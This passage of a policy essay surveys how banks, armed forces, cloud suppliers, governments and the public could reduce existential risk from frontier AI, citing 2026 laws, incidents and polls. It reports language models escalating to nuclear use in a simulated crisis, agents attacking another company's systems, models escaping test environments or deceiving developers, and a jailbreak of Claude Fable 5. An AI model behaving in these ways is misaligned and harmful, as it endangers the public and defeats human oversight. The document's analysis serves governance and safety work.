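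Banks have thought harder than most AI deployers about failures that spread between organisations. *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (Malta Financial Services Authority, 2026) reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

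The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), published in July, gives the reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of it on average, while the newest could complete all of it.

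Banks have relied on having time to fix their software. People who discover a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Once the maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the fix. AI can shorten the time before widespread attacks from weeks to hours.

A bank that tests each repair thoroughly is exposed in the meantime, but installing repairs at once may break its own systems. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost America's 500 largest companies more than $5 billion by some estimates. The approval step that would have helped the grid operators therefore weakens a bank's security by delaying repairs. A bank can reduce this risk by automating most of its tests and trying each repair on a few machines first, but it cannot eliminate it.

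Dependence on the same suppliers makes all this worse. Banks use much of the same software and a small number of AI and cloud companies, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. The European Systemic Risk Board concludes that banks are unlikely to be able to deal with this individually. EU law requires most of them to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers. Access to AI is also uncertain. Anthropic had let selected organisations use its strongest cyber model to find flaws in their own systems, but by July it had suspended access to its latest models, citing US export controls. A bank that relied on those models for its defences would have needed a replacement immediately.

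The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a letter in August from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey called cyberattacks the most immediate concern about frontier AI and asked banks to make sure they and their main technology suppliers could recover from them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) adds that banks should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines in case an attacker has altered what was there. The board has also drafted advice on using AI. According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, it includes human oversight, tests that cover AI failures, and plans for losing a supplier.

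Neither body was writing about human extinction, and people could rebuild even after a worldwide banking collapse. But the same dependence exists in systems whose failure would be more dangerous, such as power grids. The 300 grid operators failed together because they had all bought the same agent.

### Armed forces and nuclear command

Stix and colleagues say that organisations that deploy AI should refuse to give it direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. A nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe even if it did not kill everyone.

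AI could be dangerous in nuclear command even if it only gave advice. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system confidently recommended retaliation, an officer with a few minutes to decide would find it much harder to say no.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how models behave in such a crisis. At King's College London, he had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear states modelled on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from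 complete surrender to full nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games and threatened a full-scale strike in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

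| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical weapons | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of its games | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models without one, but used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. It never deliberately chose full nuclear war, which only Gemini did. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars came from a rule that simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told that this was unintended. At 10 per cent, a side that took ten such actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident, so even a leader who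 never chooses full nuclear war runs a large risk of it by repeatedly taking actions just short of it.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often AI would escalate a real crisis. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side could win by gaining enough of it, so a model that played to win had good reason to escalate. Payne cites an earlier study that found language models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but no people played his game for comparison. He also acknowledges that 21 games are few and that the deadline games used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. All three developers have since released newer models.

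The result for GPT-5.2 is still a useful warning to armed forces, because anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Armed forces that want AI advice in a crisis should test the system under time pressure, keep it separate from launch systems, and give officers other sources of information to check the advice against.

### What cloud and chip suppliers could do

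A cloud company knows who pays for its computers, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, although it usually cannot see what customers compute without breaching confidentiality. It could act as banks do, which have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. For large orders, it could check who the real buyer is, ask what the computers are for, and turn away resellers that conceal their buyers. Chip makers could do the same before a sale, but they lose most of their influence once they have delivered the chips.

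These checks would work best against secret attempts to train a frontier model, because training takes tens of thousands of chips for months. Running a stolen or escaped model takes far fewer. If one copy runs on eight chips, a thousand copies would need 8,000, and ten cloud companies could each supply 800 without any order looking unusual. Customer checks also would not help against a swarm of agents running on hacked computers, a scenario Amodei fears.

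Suppliers can also cut off service. In the blackout example, the cloud company ran the model for all 300 operators and could have stopped the agent everywhere within minutes of the first failure. But it would have needed someone to report that failure, and it would have hesitated if the operators could not work without the agent. Organisations that use AI therefore make the supplier's ability to cut off service much more useful when they report incidents and have fallback plans.

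The checks work only if most of the large suppliers take part, because a customer that one supplier turns away can try another. There are only a few large suppliers, which makes this easier. But the European Systemic Risk Board worries about this concentration, because a mistaken cut-off by one large company could stop thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies at once.

### Do deployers act too late, or on too small a scale?

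Banks and grid operators cannot prevent the damage that a model does before release, inside the company that built it. But a developer that uses a new model for its own research is also a deployer, and can restrict the model's access to the training of its successor.

The objection about scale depends on how a disaster would happen. Each grid operator that keeps its safety systems separate makes the blackout smaller, so even a few careful operators save lives. Escape is different, because a dangerous system may need only one careless host. Suppose 10,000 organisations use such a system, and each has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape is

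1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent

a year. If half of the organisations removed their risk entirely, it would fall to 39 per cent, and if nine in ten did so, to about 10 per cent. Care by deployers would help a great deal here, but voluntary care would probably leave too many exceptions.

Organisations that use AI can do least about misuse, since a group that wants to cause mass deaths will not restrict its own AI. A single organisation can also do little about the gradual loss of human influence, because competition drives it.

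The objection is weakest for nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and each can keep AI out of its launch decisions without waiting for a developer to solve misalignment or for its rivals to agree. A state that did this would lose some speed, and its generals may fear that a rival with faster systems could strike first. But a state whose weapons can survive a first strike does not need to retaliate within minutes, so it can protect its submarines and mobile missiles instead of letting AI decide whether to launch.

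## What can governments do?

A law can bind careless companies that would not take precautions voluntarily. It also helps careful companies, because their rivals cannot win customers by ignoring the law. Governments could require developers to disclose what they know, make them report incidents, run their own tests of models, require approval before release, license developers, or order a halt, listed here from weakest to strongest. By December 2026, several governments had made the first two compulsory. The stronger measures existed mostly as bills and voluntary arrangements, with a few important exceptions.

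### Disclosure and incident reports

A disclosure law makes developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, or send them to a regulator. This lowers existential risk indirectly, because outsiders can find mistakes and a company's promises can become legally binding. California, for example, can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer may still weaken the framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

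| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, Senate Bill 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
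| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European law is the strictest of the three. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and protect the models against theft. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

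Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction. The Code partly answers this objection by listing loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, left these duties in place but postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. These uses include safety components in the electricity supply, and the rules require human oversight and a way to stop the system. For another year, a European grid operator could therefore connect an agent like the one in the blackout example without being required to have those safeguards.

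Developers can use incident reports to avoid repeating each other's mistakes, and governments can use them to see that a danger is growing. But California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July, so an incident like that might be reportable only under a separate heading, for models that deceive their own developer. Since the law is meant to catch early warnings of a catastrophe, it should also cover near misses.

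The fines differ even more than the deadlines. California's $1 million fine would be negligible for a company worth $500 billion. In Europe, a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion could have to pay $1.5 billion.

The state laws may not last. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* mentions a Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws President Trump considers "onerous". In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill to suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators offers more in exchange for overriding state laws. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe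 models* (2026).

### What state testers can demand

A developer may miss a danger in its own model or play it down. Government testers have no commercial reason to approve a model, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no company should have. They could therefore lower the risk from misuse in particular, if they see the model early enough and someone acts on what they find.

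The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced testers in any government, but no law lets it demand a model, enter a company or delay a release, so it depends on developers' consent. Many consent, partly because the tests are useful to them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the institute, the US government and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its release in June. But a developer in a hurry could give the institute only a few days or refuse altogether.

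The American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and cannot compel developers either. In May the department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

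CAISI is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now also report informally to a White House office. Testers need independence from politicians as well as companies, since a White House that wanted to help a friendly company could press them to overlook a fault.

Only the EU has an office with real powers. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and get access to the model to run its own tests. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine the developer.

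### The unpublished framework in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

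The order gave officials 60 days to design the details. They had a framework by early August but still had not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it is unclear how the government would enforce a voluntary process.

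Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer's staff have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Open models, whose files anyone can download, are exempt.

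This framework could catch a model that would help criminals break into banks, but it is much less suited to existential risk. The tests measure cyber skills, so a model that was good at deceiving its supervisors or designing pathogens could fall outside the framework if its cyber scores were low. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then a company may have been using the model for months to build its successor. The exemption for open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

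### Approval and licences

Under an approval rule, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it, as with new medicines. The regulator could ask for a safety case, and a developer that could not make one would have to wait. China has the nearest thing to such a rule. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But this process mainly covers political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass it and still pose an existential risk.

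A licence can also cover what the developer does before release. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it loads fuel, and the regulator can withdraw it. A licence to develop frontier models could set conditions for security during training and for the use of new models in research. The EU, the UK and the United States have no such licence, and Trump's order expressly does not authorise one.

Three bills in the US Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

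| Bill | Who would test models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards and, if told to, limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Obtain approval before each release, under a licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Submit to evaluation, but without binding federal safety standards |

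The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with loss of control. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and the regulator could require a minimum level of human oversight in AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, 18 months could bring as much progress as three years used to. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor, and it would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

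### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

The power to halt a model is a government's strongest instrument and its last resort. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The United States has no law written for this purpose, but its government found another way to halt a model.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, which it did the same day. An official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export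 powers of its kind.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes the method as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

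Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic on the models' security while the order was in force.

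The episode shows that a determined government can take a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, as long as the developer runs the model on computers it controls. This power would be valuable if a model began to cause serious harm. But the order was aimed at foreign users and did not forbid Anthropic's American staff to use the models for research, so it would have done little about a misaligned model that was helping to build its successor. It would also have been useless against copies that had already escaped.

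Anthropic still thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Developers would then know what standard they had to meet, and officials would not have to use an export law to deal with a safety problem.

### Voluntary promises and a standards body

The White House has asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

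The agreement had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for these controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

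The promises are voluntary, and Weil's objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay applies fully to them. They may still have some effect, because all six companies know what happened to Fable 5. A company that ignored the accord would risk losing its largest market, which the government can close overnight. But that pressure depends on one administration's mood, and the public cannot see what officials ask for in return.

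In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more durable arrangement, a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Other AI leaders have endorsed the idea, as Siegler (2026) mentions in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Such a body could pay more than the civil service and so hire people who understand the newest models. It could also update its tests in weeks, whereas a legislature may need years. If every developer had to pass the same tests, none could choose a more lenient auditor.

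An AI standards body's power would depend on what happened to companies that failed to meet its standards or did not join. American stockbrokers fund a comparable body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It can expel a firm, and the law generally bars firms that do not belong from dealing with the public. A federal agency supervises it and can overrule it. Without similar legal backing, an AI standards body would have little power over the least careful developer, the one that most needs checking. It might also set standards that suited its largest members if no agency supervised it.

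### The case against strong powers

Trump's executive order attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Fortune (2026) reports that he cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

How much a rule reduces a developer's lead depends on what it delays. A 30-day review delays sales for a month, but the company can continue its research, so it loses very little of its lead. A licensing requirement that stopped training until a developer had a convincing safety case could set the developer back by a year or more. If a less careful Chinese developer then took the lead, the world might be no safer. This is a serious objection to strict licensing by one country alone, but a weak one to disclosure, incident reports and short tests.

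Regulators also make mistakes, and they tend to err on the side of blocking models. An official who allows a dangerous model will be blamed for the harm, but few people will notice the cures and inventions lost when a model is wrongly blocked. If Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5 was wrongly blocked. Customers went without it for less than three weeks, but a mistaken refusal under a licensing system could last much longer.

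A government might also abuse its power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the centralisation of power among the most likely causes of a catastrophe. An administration gains this sort of power if it secretly decides which models the public may use and keeps early access for itself and its chosen partners. It could then punish a company for its politics and claim that the reason is classified.

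Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about being shut out of the White House framework, and Siegler notes that cynics see talk of slowing down as an attempt by the leading companies to "pull up the drawbridge". California and New York reduce this problem by imposing their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company with a very efficient training method could one day build a dangerous model while staying below every threshold.

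Most of these objections are arguments for designing government powers better. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would make errors and favouritism rarer and easier to correct. They would not resolve the objection about China, which only an international agreement could remove.

### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against a danger that could be grave and irreversible. Extinction is as grave and irreversible as harm can be, and most experts agree that the chance is above zero. Druzin and colleagues regard precaution as a general principle of international law, so it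 would apply even to states that had signed no treaty on AI. They combine it with the right to life. Human rights law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people against threats from others, which could include AI companies.

There is a precedent for using human rights in this way. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ordered the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, partly because of the right to life. The court could rely on a broad scientific consensus about climate change, but Druzin and colleagues accept that there is none about extinction from AI.

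The legal status of the precautionary principle is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute its exact scope, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law. The main treaty on the right to life also does little to bind the two countries that matter most. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it, and the United States maintains that it does not apply outside American territory. No court could force either country to act. A state that accepted the duty to regulate would still have to decide how, since a disclosure law and a complete ban could both count as regulation. The argument is therefore most useful to people who want to sue or lobby governments that already take human rights courts seriously, mainly in Europe.

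### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

Governments have so far preferred declarations to binding rules. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be useful, because a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped its test environment can check its own environment for the same weakness. But without the two leading countries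 in AI, the call cannot limit how fast anyone builds more powerful models.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He had already urged leaders in January 2024 to deal with the "existential threat" of runaway AI development. The UN includes every country that would have to take part, but it cannot bind its most powerful members without their consent, and treaties among nearly 200 states usually take much longer than a year.

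The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use a smaller group, the G20 of large economies. On 30 November he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An advantage of the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either of them could weaken the compact.

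Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. But Britain could give the AI Security Institute legal powers over companies that operate in the country without waiting for anyone else, and it would have a stronger case for asking other countries to regulate their markets if it had already regulated its own.

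### Checking a deal between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China to slow frontier development would answer the strongest objection to strict rules, but each side would need to know whether the other was keeping to it. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos. Today they can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one to customers.

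The easiest thing to check is the size of a training run. Suppose a treaty prohibited runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold in California's law. A modern AI chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips needed would be

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

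A site with about 28,800 chips would draw about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. That is as much as some 30,000 American homes use, and it would be hard to hide from a rival's intelligence service. But if better methods cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years about 3,200 chips could produce an equally capable model. They would draw only 4.5 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres. The treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

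Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. American export controls depend on the same knowledge, and they have not always worked. Hashim and colleagues describe December hearings in which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. If a manufacturer can lose track of its own chips, a foreign inspector will find tracking them even harder, especially once China makes more chips itself.

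To verify limits on AI, two governments could fit chips or data centres with devices that record how much computing takes place and in what pattern, without revealing the models or the data. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices and was not using them to spy. Limits on AI that improves itself would be the hardest to verify, because research on it can consist of many small experiments, and inspectors would have to see a company's most valuable secrets to tell what the experiments were for.

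Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. If a secret project needed two years to gain a decisive lead and the other side would probably discover it within six months, there would be little point in cheating. But that margin shrinks as AI speeds up research. If the same project needed only four months, it could succeed before anyone noticed, so a deal that is barely verifiable now may not be verifiable in a few years.

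## What can the public do?

Governments can constrain careless companies, but politicians need votes, and the strongest AI bills in Washington do not yet have enough support to pass. Citizens can build that support by voting and protesting. They can also stop buying a company's products, sue it or, if they work there, speak out about what they know.

### What people think

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 American adults surveyed by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports almost the same figure, 63 per cent, for February, months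 before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The unease therefore does not come mainly from the summer's incidents.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, reports that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat). The question doesn't measure probability, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI than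 stop it.

People who say they worry about extinction when a pollster mentions it may have other priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A politician could win his vote without doing anything about existential risk. The issue may also be turning partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

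Few people think first of the public when considering who should deal with AI's dangers. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans who should do so. Respondents answered in their own words and could name several parties.

| Who should address the harms | Share who named them |
|---|---|
| Regulators and government bodies | 48.9% |
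| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

The other 93 per cent of participants did not mention the public, but they might still hold it responsible. The sample was also unusual, because 93 per cent of the participants used generative AI. The survey dealt with everyday failures such as false answers, not extinction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), an older survey of 400 American voters, did cover existential risks. More than half of the voters wanted international bodies to manage the dangers, and about 26 per cent chose technology companies.

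### Votes

The Democrats won back control of Congress in November's midterm elections, and they stress the need to regulate AI, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But the election was not a vote on existential risk. Ortutay and Sanders single out data centres as the AI issue in the major races. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. President Trump can also veto bills until January 2029.

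A single vote almost never decides an election, but it can still be worth a lot when the stakes are this high. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election of 2008. Suppose one candidate's policies would lower the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which would save eight million lives in expectation. A vote for that candidate would then save

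8,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 0.13 lives

or about one life for every seven or eight votes. Few people can do that much good in an hour. However, the voter has to know which candidate would lower the risk, and a vote for the wrong one would do as much harm.

### Petitions and protest

Petitions are easy to sign, but developers can easily ignore them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer paused, though the letter did get politicians and journalists to discuss the subject.

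Protests can change votes if they are large enough. The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues studied the first big rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, in April 2009. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were larger than where it rained, and the Republicans won more votes in the next year's elections. Since the weather was a matter of chance, the larger rallies probably caused the extra votes. Protests about AI have been far smaller. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety on 5 October, the Associated Press photographed "a small group of people" with signs outside.

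### Boycotts

If a million people cancelled a chatbot subscription of 20 dollars a month, a developer with yearly revenue of 50 billion dollars would lose 240 million dollars a year, or about 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Many of those customers would switch to a competitor. This could help if the competitor were more careful, but customers can't easily tell which company is more careful. A large bank or hospital group has much more influence, because it can refuse to sign a contract worth millions until the developer accepts outside tests.

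Boycotts work best against one decision that a company can easily reverse. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. German drivers stopped buying petrol from Shell, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. A comparable demand for AI might be that OpenAI let its outside assessors publish their findings about models that only the company uses. "Stop the race" would be a much harder demand for any one company to meet.

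### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and name five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Swenson adds that the non-profits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. No court had ruled by the day after the filing.

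This lawsuit seeks a court order before the harm occurs, whereas most lawsuits over AI seek compensation, which would be useless after extinction. The non-profits can also quote the defendants, such as Amodei, who said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

The non-profits first have to show that the companies cost them money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats, an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 in a case about a health insurer. Persuading a judge that training a model is unlawful will be much harder, because no statute forbids it. The executives' warnings are evidence of danger, but not that anyone broke a law. Even a complete victory would not bind developers in China. The case could still be valuable if it lasts long enough for the non-profits to demand internal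 documents. Four of the five companies are also defending an antitrust suit brought by subscribers.

### Citizens' assemblies

Häggström's idea of collective consent requires voters who understand AI risk, but most people have no time to study it. In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick people by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear experts who disagree, discuss what they hear over several weekends and make recommendations.

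An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. The next year, 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum. Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens on AI in 2024, but its members could only advise. Governments often ignore such advice. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but ministers and parliament weakened many of them. An assembly on AI would probably matter most if a government promised in advance to hold a vote on its recommendations.

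### Employees who resign or report

Employees know things that voters and customers cannot find out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

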